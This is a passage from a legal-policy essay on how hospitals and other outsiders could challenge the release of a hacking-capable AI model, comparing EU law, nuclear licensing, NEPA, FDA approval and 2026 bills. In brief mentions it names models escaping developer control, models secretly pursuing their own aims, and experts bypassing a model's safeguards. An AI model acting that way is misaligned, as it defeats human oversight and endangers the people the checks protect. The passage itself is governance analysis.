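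If the Commission did nothing, the hospital could rarely take it to court. Under the EU treaties, a private party can generally challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. In *Plaumann* (1963), the Court of Justice read "individually" very narrowly, requiring that the decision affect the challenger because of qualities that set him apart from everyone else. A German clementine importer therefore could not contest the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its import duty, because anyone could import clementines. In *Carvalho* (2021), the Court dismissed a case by families from several countries who said the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them. It reasoned that climate change affecting each person differently did not make any of them individually concerned. Under this test, the more people a model endangers, the harder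 it is for any of them to show individual concern. American judges, by contrast, have said that widespread harm does not rule out a suit.

A suit over the Commission's failure to act faces similar limits. The plaintiff must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond, a wait that alone is twice the hospitals' 30 days. The plaintiff must also show that the Commission owed them a decision, but the Act lets the Commission choose whether to open a case. A developer does not face these limits, because the Commission addresses any fine or recall to the developer, who can challenge it directly.

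Europeans may do better by suing the developer. Approved consumer organisations can enforce the AI Act under the EU's directive on representative actions. They can ask a national court for an injunction against a breach that harms or may harm consumers, without proving that anyone has suffered a loss. It is an open question whether this covers a developer that skips its risk assessment before release. The hospitals are not consumers, but an approved patients' group could try.

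## What would a licensing system add?

At present a developer may release a model unless somebody finds a way to stop it. A licensing law would reverse this by making release illegal until an agency had approved it. In the hospitals' case, the developer would have to wait even without a court order, and would have to include its test results in its application. The agency's answer would be a final decision that a court could review.

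A licensing system would not automatically give the hospitals a right to take part, so Congress would have to decide who may object, as it did for nuclear power in 1954.

### How a reactor gets its licence

The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to build or run a reactor without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. A company applies with a detailed safety analysis of its design and site. The NRC's engineers check the analysis, ask for whatever is missing and write a safety evaluation.

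Meanwhile the NRC announces the application in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the NRC's long-standing hearing rules, anyone who wants to become a party to the case has 60 days to file a petition to intervene. A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, rules on the petition.

The petitioner must show an interest that the licence could affect. The board borrows the courts' rules on standing but relaxes them for neighbours. In cases about new power reactors, it presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles has standing, so a neighbour can object without proving that an accident is likely. A federal court applying *Clapper* would dismiss the same person's case for lack of standing.

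The petitioner's next, harder step is to raise at least one specific objection, explain why it matters to the licence, and support it with facts or expert opinion. An objection that the application assumes a three-metre flood when the river once rose five metres might qualify, but a general claim that the reactor is unsafe would not. Petitioners cannot use the hearing to argue that the NRC's own regulations are too weak, and they must find this support before they can demand documents from the company. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld these requirements in 1990.

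If the board admits an objection, it holds a hearing on that point, and the company has the burden of proof. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then, within 60 days of the final order, to a federal court of appeals. An objector's best chance is at the hearing, because the court is unlikely to re-examine the NRC's scientific judgments. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when the NRC makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

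A new reactor has to wait for all this, but a change to an existing licence may not have to. In 1980 an appeals court held that the NRC should have offered a hearing before letting the operator of the damaged Three Mile Island plant vent radioactive gas. Congress responded in 1983 by allowing a licence change to take effect before the hearing if the NRC finds that the change involves no significant hazards. AI developers update their models constantly, so an AI licensing law would need a similar rule. That rule would give developers a strong incentive to describe a much more capable model as an update.

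### Shut out in West Texas

In September 2021 the NRC licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state objected in letters and comments but never petitioned to intervene. Fasken, a business that owns land in the area, did petition. The NRC denied the petition because it didn't raise a material dispute, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The appeals court in Washington upheld the denial.

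Texas and Fasken then sued in the Fifth Circuit, which cancelled the licence. The court reasoned that anyone may challenge an agency for exceeding its legal powers, whether or not they took part in the agency's proceeding. Holland & Knight (2025) notes that four other appeals courts disagreed.

In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. One federal statute allows only a "party aggrieved" to seek review of a licence, and the Atomic Energy Act treats only the applicant and successful intervenors as parties. Texas was neither. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) calls this reasoning formalist. The Court never decided whether the NRC had the power to license the nuclear waste site, so Texas could not get an answer to that question even though the site was within its borders.

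The Pacific Legal Foundation's *What the Court got wrong in NRC v. Texas* objects that the NRC tightly controls who can join its proceedings, and reports that 11 parties tried to intervene in this one. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that Texas and Fasken had already done enough to count as parties. The majority answered that anyone the NRC turns away can challenge that refusal in court. This is fair to Texas, which never tried to intervene, but less reassuring for Fasken, because a court reviewing a refusal asks whether the NRC applied its rules on objections correctly and may never decide whether the licence is lawful.

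If Congress copied these rules for AI, the definition of a "party" would matter as much as the safety standard. A hospital that the agency kept out of a licensing proceeding could be worse off than under ordinary administrative law, which lets anyone with standing challenge a final decision.

### Pressure to go faster

The US government is trying to speed up nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to work efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, streamline public hearings and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He complained in the order that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Licensing is only part of the reason, since reactors also became very expensive to build.

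On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a wider law on energy permits. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee blames "red tape and frivolous litigation" for holding up power plants, pipelines and factories (*Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). A Congress that takes this view of power plants is unlikely to give the public generous hearing rights over AI models.

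### From licences to tests

Licensing AI models was a more popular idea in 2023. That July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed safety standards for the most capable models. Governments would enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to deploy such a model. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, and people harmed by AI could sue. A later model bill, summarised by thezvi in *RTFB*, would have created a new federal agency with emergency powers.

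The same two senators had become more cautious by September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would forbid developers to release a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations unless they take part in an Energy Department testing programme. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they violated the law.

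But the bill sets no pass mark. A developer could release a model that did terribly in testing, and the bill doesn't require the developer to wait for the results. The testing would be classified, and the public would have no role in it. Licensing appears only as an option for the Energy Secretary to consider in a report to Congress, alongside others that include nationalisation.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators pressed for a vote after the summer's AI break-ins, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". The Speaker of the House warned against smothering innovation, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe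 models, and override state AI laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill of 2026 is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. Like every bill in this Congress, it lapses if not passed by early January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act would require licenses for the evaluators who inspect AI developers, but not for the models. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. The developer could release models without waiting for these reports. The evaluator would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and would also cover models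 that the developer uses only internally.

The government could stop a model through an emergency order if the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk is a present or impending risk of an incident that passes SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

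Until a final order followed, a court could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If a developer defied an order, a judge would have to enforce it without asking whether the harm was irreparable, the test that defeated the case against the Navy's sonar. No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably have barred June's ninety-minute export letter, if officials were worried about a risk that large.

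The bill would give outsiders little power to challenge an AI system. Members of the public could report a safety incident only after it happened, and the department "may" review their reports, whereas it must review developers' reports. Only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. If the Secretary did nothing, the hospitals would face the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, because the bill says that the Secretary "may" act.

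Challengers might have a better chance if the Secretary issued an order and later cancelled it. The bill requires written reasons for a cancellation, so there would be a dated decision to challenge, and the exemption that protects export-control decisions would not apply. They would still need standing.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill uses the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators if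 the payment did not depend on the results.

The biggest difference is who decides whether to block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model and defend the order afterwards. Under the draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complains that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

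That criticism seems fair, though a judge would presumably hear about the danger anyway, since the department has to prove it. Calvin's other complaint is more serious for plaintiffs. He says the draft would prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would close the route that the four nonprofits and Florida are using. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates attacked it. Its head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough".

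There is a reasonable case for putting a judge in charge. In June the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models without consulting other agencies, and an official who can act that fast against a dangerous model can do the same to a company the administration dislikes. A court case would also be more public than an agency's internal review, and the hospitals could ask to file a brief. But the model could stay in use during the case unless the judge granted a temporary order.

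The table compares these proposals with a reactor licence.

| | What triggers a check | Who has to prove what | Does release wait? | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | An application to build or run a reactor | The company, that it meets the safety rules | Yes | Intervene, with an interest and a specific objection |
| Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 training operations | Nobody; there is no pass mark | Only until the developer joins the programme | Nothing |
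| FRONTIER Act | Developer's size, for regular assessments; imminent catastrophic risk, for an order | The Commerce Department, to its own hearing officer | No, unless the department orders it | Report incidents |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation; imminent catastrophic risk, for an order | The Commerce Department, to a federal judge | No, unless the judge orders it | No role reported |

None of the three AI proposals would create a nuclear-style licensing system. Under both 2026 proposals, a model is legal until the government proves otherwise.

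### Are licences a good idea?

Critics of licensing often say that it protects big companies, which can afford the paperwork. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by putting the heaviest duties on the largest developers, and in a press release Rep. Obernolte's office presents the Act's spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller ones. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could train a model that can hack into hospital computer systems, and it would not need an outside evaluator. A licence requirement based on a model's abilities would cover that start-up, but it would also mean more paperwork for small companies.

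Industry may also capture its inspectors. Evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, and Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The Foundation for American Innovation, defending the FRONTIER Act, replies that licensed evaluators will compete on their reputations and can lose their licences for shoddy work. It adds that no developer wants an evaluator known for being slow or expensive, which is close to Bullock's own argument. The threat of losing a licence is a better safeguard than reputation, but it depends on the office that enforces it. A LessWrong post argues, in the words of its title, that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

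A licence can cause delay, and much depends on what happens if the agency runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework that makes testing before release compulsory but lets developers release anyway if the testers miss a deadline. Under that rule, systems are more likely to be released before testing is finished when the testers are busy. Making the developer wait instead gives the agency no reason to hurry, so a sensible law might set a deadline, allow one short extension and charge developers enough to pay for the agency's staff.

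A US licence would not stop a developer abroad from publishing weights. It could bind foreign companies that sell to Americans, but a criminal can download a model from anywhere. This weakens the case for a ban more than the case for a delay. Suppose a foreign model with the same hacking skills appears three months after the American one. Holding back the American model until then would still prevent about a quarter of the year's five expected intrusions, or $12.5 million of damage at $10 million per intrusion, and would give the hospitals time to replace the scheduling program.

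The hardest problem is that the tests are weak. The NRC can compare a reactor with a numerical benchmark of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of core damage, but nobody has an equivalent for AI. An agency that demanded convincing proof of safety might refuse every advanced model, while one that accepted the existing tests would be approving models on weak evidence. But an agency can check whether a model can break into a particular program, so a licence would probably work better for hacking than for the risk that a model secretly pursues its own aims.

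### The hospitals at a licence hearing

Suppose Congress extended the nuclear licensing rules to AI models. A developer applies for a license, and the public version of its application discloses that the model broke into a hospital network through the scheduling program. Hospitals then have 60 days to respond, twice as long as they had before.

The obvious equivalent of living near a reactor is running the software that the model can attack. If the agency presumes that anyone running that software has an interest, the 20 exposed hospitals qualify and nobody has to argue over whether a 25% risk is "substantial". The other 480 probably do not qualify, and neither does a safety researcher who is simply worried.

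The hospitals then need an objection that the board will admit, which must be more specific than "This model will endanger patients." They could argue that the developer's safeguards do not stop the model from exploiting the scheduling program, because the developer tested them against simple requests and attackers will disguise theirs. They could support this with a statement from security specialists who have bypassed similar safeguards on the developer's current model.

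At the hearing, the developer has to prove that its safeguards work. If the experts disagree and the board finds the evidence evenly balanced, the developer loses, whereas in court the hospitals would lose because a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win. For a technology that nobody can measure well, this shift in the burden of proof may be the most valuable thing a licence offers.

The board would probably not refuse the licence outright, but it could require the developer to block hacking requests or to wait until the hospitals have replaced the program. Either condition would be close to what the hospitals wanted from a judge. If the developer planned to publish the weights, only the delay would help, because users could remove the block.

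The nuclear rules allow 60 days for petitions, 25 for the company's answer, 7 for a reply and 45 for the board to rule on who may take part. That is 137 days before anybody hears evidence, slightly longer than Hunt's whole case lasted. Waiting that long would prevent about two intrusions, worth some $19 million, but might cost the developer far more. An AI agency would need a much faster timetable, which would leave hospitals less time to hire experts.

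The hospitals might also lose their other options. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that federal law leaves the states no say over the safety of nuclear plants, although a year later it allowed people with radiation injuries to seek damages under state law. If Congress wrote an AI licensing law in the same way, a state judge could no longer stop a licensed model as a public nuisance. (Developers, for their part, would say that a licence to publish weights violates free speech.)

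The hearing covers only what people know when it takes place. If the hospitals found a second flaw a month after the agency granted the licence, the nuclear rules would let them petition the agency to suspend it. The agency could refuse, and the courts would not review its refusal, as in *Heckler v. Chaney*.

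## What would an environmental-style impact review add?

Congress could also require an impact review, which is weaker than a licence. Officials would have to study the consequences of a decision and publish their findings before making it, but they would remain free to go ahead. The American model is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Opponents of the frost bacteria and the engineered alfalfa used it to win their delays.

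### How the review works

NEPA applies to a "major federal action", usually a project that the federal government builds, pays for or approves. Since 2023 the definition has excluded private projects that get little or no federal money or have so little federal involvement that no agency can control the outcome.

The agency first checks whether the project belongs to a category that normally does no significant harm, such as routine maintenance. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA, has estimated that about 95% of reviews end there. The Government Accountability Office repeated that figure in 2014 but noted that government-wide data were not readily available. If the agency is unsure about the effects, or expects them to be minor, it writes a fairly short environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it must write a full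 environmental impact statement, which fewer than 1% of projects need. The statement covers the project's effects, unavoidable harm, alternatives, and any resources the project would permanently use up.

The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) describes a typical full review. Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway out of an oil-producing region. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, published a draft statement in October 2020, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. Its final statement was over 3,600 pages long. The Board approved the railway in December 2021, after deciding that the benefits outweighed the environmental harm.

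Opponents can then go to court, but the judge reviews how the agency reached its decision and cannot overturn the decision for being unwise. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". An agency may still approve a project after disclosing that it would have a terrible effect.

### Suing over a skipped step

People who sue early usually fail because the harm is too far off. A skipped review is easier to challenge because the agency has already broken the law by not doing a required review. In a footnote to the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), Justice Scalia wrote that someone with a procedural right that protects his own concrete interest can enforce it "without meeting all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy". His example was someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam.

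Ripeness is also easy to show. In *Ohio Forestry Association, Inc. v. Sierra Club* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the Sierra Club had sued too early over a plan for an Ohio forest because it could wait for a decision about particular trees. Justice Breyer contrasted the plan with a failure to follow NEPA, which a person with standing can challenge when it happens because "the claim can never get riper". Waiting would add no evidence about whether the agency followed the procedure.

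A law of this kind would let the hospitals sue much sooner. Suppose a federal agency had to publish a study of hacking risks before approving a training run, but approved the run without publishing the study. The exposed hospitals could go to court that day, months before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

Challengers would still need to show an injury, because Scalia's footnote relaxes only the rules on timing and remedy. The footnote also says that people living at the other end of the country from the dam could not sue. In *Summers* the Court called injury a "hard floor" that Congress cannot remove, and appeals courts generally ask whether the agency's decision makes the injury reasonably probable. A review requirement would therefore not help a safety researcher who is merely worried. It would help the 20 hospitals with the flawed scheduling program a lot once tests put their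 risk at 25%, but they could still lose for lack of a probable injury during training, when their risk might be only about 4%.

### Why NEPA does not reach a model release

A company that publishes a model's weights needs no federal approval, so there is no federal action to review. The Commerce Department's voluntary tests probably don't count as federal action, because the department cannot use them to stop a release. The collider's opponents lost for the same reason.

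The harm also has to come through the physical environment. The Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) arose from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged one of the plant's two reactors. When the NRC considered letting the other one restart, local residents argued that living in fear of a second accident would make them ill and damage their communities. The justices unanimously held that the NRC did not have to study these effects. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "a risk of an accident is not an effect on the physical environment". He gave the example of federal rules so strict that hospitals had to close and patients suffered. NEPA would not require an impact statement for those rules, and by the same reasoning it would not require one for a cyberattack that shut down a hospital's computers.

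Rehnquist wrote that asking an agency to study the effects of an accident, if one did occur, would be "an entirely different case," and the NRC had already studied those effects. An agency would therefore not have to study the public's dread of AI, but it might have to study a chemical leak from a hacked factory.

Appeals courts have disagreed about whether an environmental review must consider a deliberate attack. In 2006 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not simply refuse to consider a terrorist attack on a store of spent nuclear fuel. Three years later another appeals court decided the opposite about a plant in New Jersey, reasoning that an attacker breaks the chain of causation between the agency's decision and the harm. The California challengers gained little from winning, because the NRC then wrote an assessment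 concluding that an attack would have no significant effect, and the same court upheld it in 2011.

*Seven County* strengthens the New Jersey view. A lower court had cancelled the Utah railway's approval because the Board had not fully studied the extra oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that an agency need not study separate projects that other people might start as a result, especially projects it has no authority over. He told judges to defer heavily to the agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. Even a flawed impact statement does not necessarily invalidate an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. Three other justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully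 have turned down the railway because of what people did with the oil.

Anyone who copied NEPA for AI would have to deal with both opinions. Much of the harm from a released model comes from what other people do with it, and an agency following Kavanaugh's opinion could leave that harm out of its review. Congress would need to require the review to cover misuse and let the agency refuse a release because of it. The plaintiffs in the frost bacteria case won because the official review was so thin, but they might lose today because a judge could ask whether a longer review would have changed the agency's decision.

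Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, counts eighteen NEPA cases at the Supreme Court since 1970, all lost by the environmental side. Glicksman, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, finds the Court's new enthusiasm for deference odd because it recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what statutes mean. Kavanaugh answers that interpreting a statute is a job for judges, while deciding which details belong in a report is mostly a question of fact. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with little to challenge once an agency has written something on each required topic.

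### Fewer federal rules, and a stronger state law

From 1978 a single set of federal regulations set out how every agency should carry out a review. President Trump revoked the order behind them in January 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that had written the regulations, withdrew them that year and made the withdrawal final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It received about 108,385 public submissions, some 457 of them unique, and adopted the rule without changes. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) itself remains in force, and ENR's *Trump White House Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded* (2026) reports that each agency had until the end of February 2026 to write its own procedures. Some agencies have made public comment on a draft statement optional.

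More than a dozen states have similar laws, and California's is one of the strictest. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, a public agency that finds significant harm must reduce it where feasible, or explain what benefits justify accepting it. Standing is also easier, because state judges let citizens sue to make officials do their public duty. But this law too covers only physical effects and projects that a public body carries out, funds or approves, and a San Francisco company doesn't need a permit to release a model. California is also cutting the law back. In 2025, legislators exempted much urban housing and many advanced factories.

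### Impact assessments for AI

Some governments already require AI-specific assessments, mostly for systems that help make decisions about individuals. Canada has the longest experience with them. Since April 2020, its federal departments have had to fill in a questionnaire about a system, its data and the people it affects before automating all or part of an administrative decision. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. At the two highest levels a human must make the final decision, and at the top level the system also needs the Treasury Board's approval.

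The department must publish the results before the system goes live, but there is no set waiting period in which the public could object. Nobody can go to court just because the assessment is poor. Someone who loses a benefit can ask the Federal Court to review that decision, and could use the published assessment as evidence.

Compliance looks patchy. In 2024 Joanna Redden, of Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tested. The government had published fewer than 20 assessments at the time. The gap overstates the problem, since the rules exempt national security systems and many older tools, and do not cover tools that play no part in decisions about people. But the gap is still large enough to suggest that some departments did not do the work. There is very little evidence about whether the questionnaire has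 led departments to change or abandon a system.

The EU's AI Act will require a fundamental-rights assessment from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to judge a person's credit or price life or health insurance. They must describe whom the system might harm, how, and what they would do about it. They must send the results to a national regulator before first using the system, but they do not have to wait for a reply. Public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database, though entries for police and migration systems are in a part closed to the public. People can complain to the regulator, but the Act does not give them a specific right to sue over a bad assessment. Compliance can't be measured yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed this duty to December 2027, along with the other rules for such systems.

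Neither scheme would help the hospitals, because the duty falls on the organisation that uses an AI system to make decisions, and the hospitals fear a model that criminals will use.

A New York City law shows what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish a yearly bias audit of any software that largely replaces human judgment in hiring. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, but outsiders could not tell which.

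A flawed assessment can help challengers win when the law lets them contest it. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, sued the South Wales police over cameras that matched faces in a crowd against a watchlist. British law already required an assessment of the risks to privacy. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the police, partly because they had wrongly assumed in their assessment that the scanning did not interfere with anyone's right to privacy. Bridges did not have to prove that the software had misidentified him. But the police had been using the cameras since 2017, and they resumed using them after rewriting their policies.

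### Asking Congress first

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, proposes a much stronger check on the government's own use of AI. Congress would list the areas where abuse would be most dangerous, such as criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and the domestic use of troops, and AI would be illegal there by default. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, test results and the people allowed to operate it. Congress could negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law permitting that system.

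O'Keefe's main reason is that human employees restrain a government. They can refuse an unlawful order, and they worry about prosecution and their reputations, but an AI system might obey. He imagines a system that combines data from many agencies, finds thousands of undetected crimes and recommends whom to prosecute. A malicious government could use it against its opponents, and a defendant would struggle to prove that prosecutors had chosen him for that reason.

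The permission would be a public law, though parts of the proposal behind it might be classified. The wait would last until both houses agreed, which might never happen. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked but thinks an automated executive without closer supervision would be worse. He would exempt testing and narrow AI tools, and would create an office of technical experts who answer only to Congress. He does not discuss the possibility that a president could veto the original ban.

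Enforcement is the weakest part of O'Keefe's proposal. He wants civil and criminal penalties for officials and suppliers who deliberately break the rule, but does not mention private lawsuits. The executive branch would therefore normally have to prosecute its own staff. His model is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not granted, and prosecutors appear never to have convicted anyone under it. A defendant could argue that an unapproved system had singled him out, but judges might still admit the evidence, since they have rarely excluded it when soldiers broke a similar ban on helping the police.

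Congressional approval could also make a system harder to challenge. A judge can ask whether an agency gave good reasons for its decision, but not whether Congress did. Once a law permitted the system, an objector would have to show that the law was unconstitutional or that officials had gone beyond its terms.

### Paperwork, delay and a record

Kavanaugh complained in *Seven County* that project opponents had turned NEPA into a tool for delay and that nervous agencies had responded with ever longer environmental impact statements. He thought this had made wind turbines, railways and data centres, among other things, scarcer and more expensive.

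There is good evidence of delay. A federal count in 2020 found that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building, studied 387 NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the average case ended more than four years after the agency finished its review. Those were the disputes that people fought hardest, so the typical project waits much less. Construction of the Utah railway had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled against its opponents, 41 months after the approval.

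Some accounts of delays under NEPA overstate the law's role. In *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction*, Driggs, Thomas and Granier blame NEPA for a 17-year delay at the Kensington gold mine in Alaska, but the Kensington dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 2009 was about the Clean Water Act. Driggs and Thomas represented a mining association in the Utah case.

For AI, a delay of years would amount to a ban, since developers replace their models within months. The 2023 amendments to NEPA limit an impact statement to 150 pages and two years, which is still far too slow. A questionnaire like Canada's is quick, but the department using it scores itself. A workable AI review would probably need to be faster than an impact statement and more independent than a questionnaire, with a deadline of a few weeks, outside testers, and a short pause for objections between publishing the review and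 releasing the system. Courts have developed the relaxed rules on procedural rights almost entirely in suits against the government, so giving the duty to an agency would be safer than giving it to the developer.

The hospitals would benefit most from the information. They have spent the whole dispute trying to get test results that only the developer holds, and a published review would give them the main findings without a lawsuit. At five additional intrusions a year, delaying the release by a month prevents about 0.4 intrusions, or roughly $4 million in damage. But if the hospitals learn in time which program is vulnerable, they can replace it and prevent nearly all five. The agency would have to warn them privately, because a public report naming the scheduling program would also tell criminals what to attack.

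## What would approval on the model of new drugs add?

An agency that has written an impact review may still approve a harmful project. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, must refuse a new drug unless the maker proves that it is safe and that it works, and the company cannot sell the drug without approval. People who fear the drug therefore do not have to prove in court that it is dangerous.

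Until 1938 an American company could sell a medicine without testing it for safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company dissolved a popular treatment for strep throat in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, after checking only the product's flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, as Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024). The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that they contained alcohol.

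Congress required proof of safety the next year. In 1962 it added proof of effectiveness, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Few American babies were harmed, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept asking the company for better evidence. The 1962 law also ended a 1938 rule that let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Now a drug has to wait for the agency's decision, even if the agency is slow.

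### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company usually tests a new drug on animals before it asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. It then waits 30 days. If the FDA sees a problem, it can order a clinical hold, which stops the trial from starting. If the company hears nothing, it can go ahead, according to WCG's *Can a protocol get IRB approval during the 30-day IND waiting period?*

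The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Application* rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describe three phases of trials. In phase 1 the company gives the drug to between 20 and 80 people, mainly to learn about side effects and doses. In phase 2 it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to test whether it works. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people and gives a fuller picture of benefits and risks. These trials will therefore usually reveal that a drug poisons one person in ten before thousands have taken it.

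The company then submits an application with its results, manufacturing data and a proposed label covering the drug's uses, doses and warnings. The FDA aims to decide on most applications within ten months of accepting them for review. It can attach conditions to approval, such as special training for the doctors who prescribe the drug.

After approval, the company must report serious side effects and often has to run more trials. The FDA can also withdraw its approval, but that can take years. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on early evidence. A larger trial in 2019 found no benefit, but the maker resisted withdrawal and the drug stayed approved until 2023.

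Drug approval rules give companies a reason to run tests they might otherwise skip. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. It contrasts this with AI, where a rich company can treat fines as an ordinary expense. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that drug companies want to stay on good terms with a regulator that will soon judge their next product. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would have at least as much reason to do so.

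### The doctors who opposed an approved drug

If the FDA refuses a drug, its maker can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court. Outsiders mostly have to petition the agency. The FDA is supposed to respond within 180 days, but it can send an interim reply instead. Three anti-abortion groups petitioned the FDA in 2002 to cancel its approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, and the agency took more than 13 years to refuse.

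The Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows how hard it is for outsiders to go to court instead. The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 for use up to seven weeks into a pregnancy and required three visits to a doctor. In 2016 it extended the limit to ten weeks and required only one visit, and in 2021 it stopped enforcing that requirement. Four anti-abortion medical associations and several doctors sued in 2022. A Texas judge suspended the approval, but the Supreme Court kept the drug available while the case continued.

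In June 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that people the government regulates can usually sue easily, but that challenging its regulation of someone else is much harder. The plaintiffs neither prescribed nor used mifepristone, so they had to show that other people's predictable reactions to the FDA's decisions would injure them.

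The doctors feared having to complete abortions, against their consciences, for women who arrived in emergency rooms with complications. The Court agreed that this would be a real injury, but federal law lets doctors refuse, and the plaintiffs could not identify any doctor who had been forced to act against conscience since 2000. The doctors also said that treating these women would take time from other patients and might raise their insurance costs. Kavanaugh found no good evidence of this and also thought the connection too remote. If the government raised a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour, he wrote, an emergency room doctor could not sue over the extra crash victims. Almost every drug has side effects, so the doctors' theory would have let any doctor challenge almost any approval.

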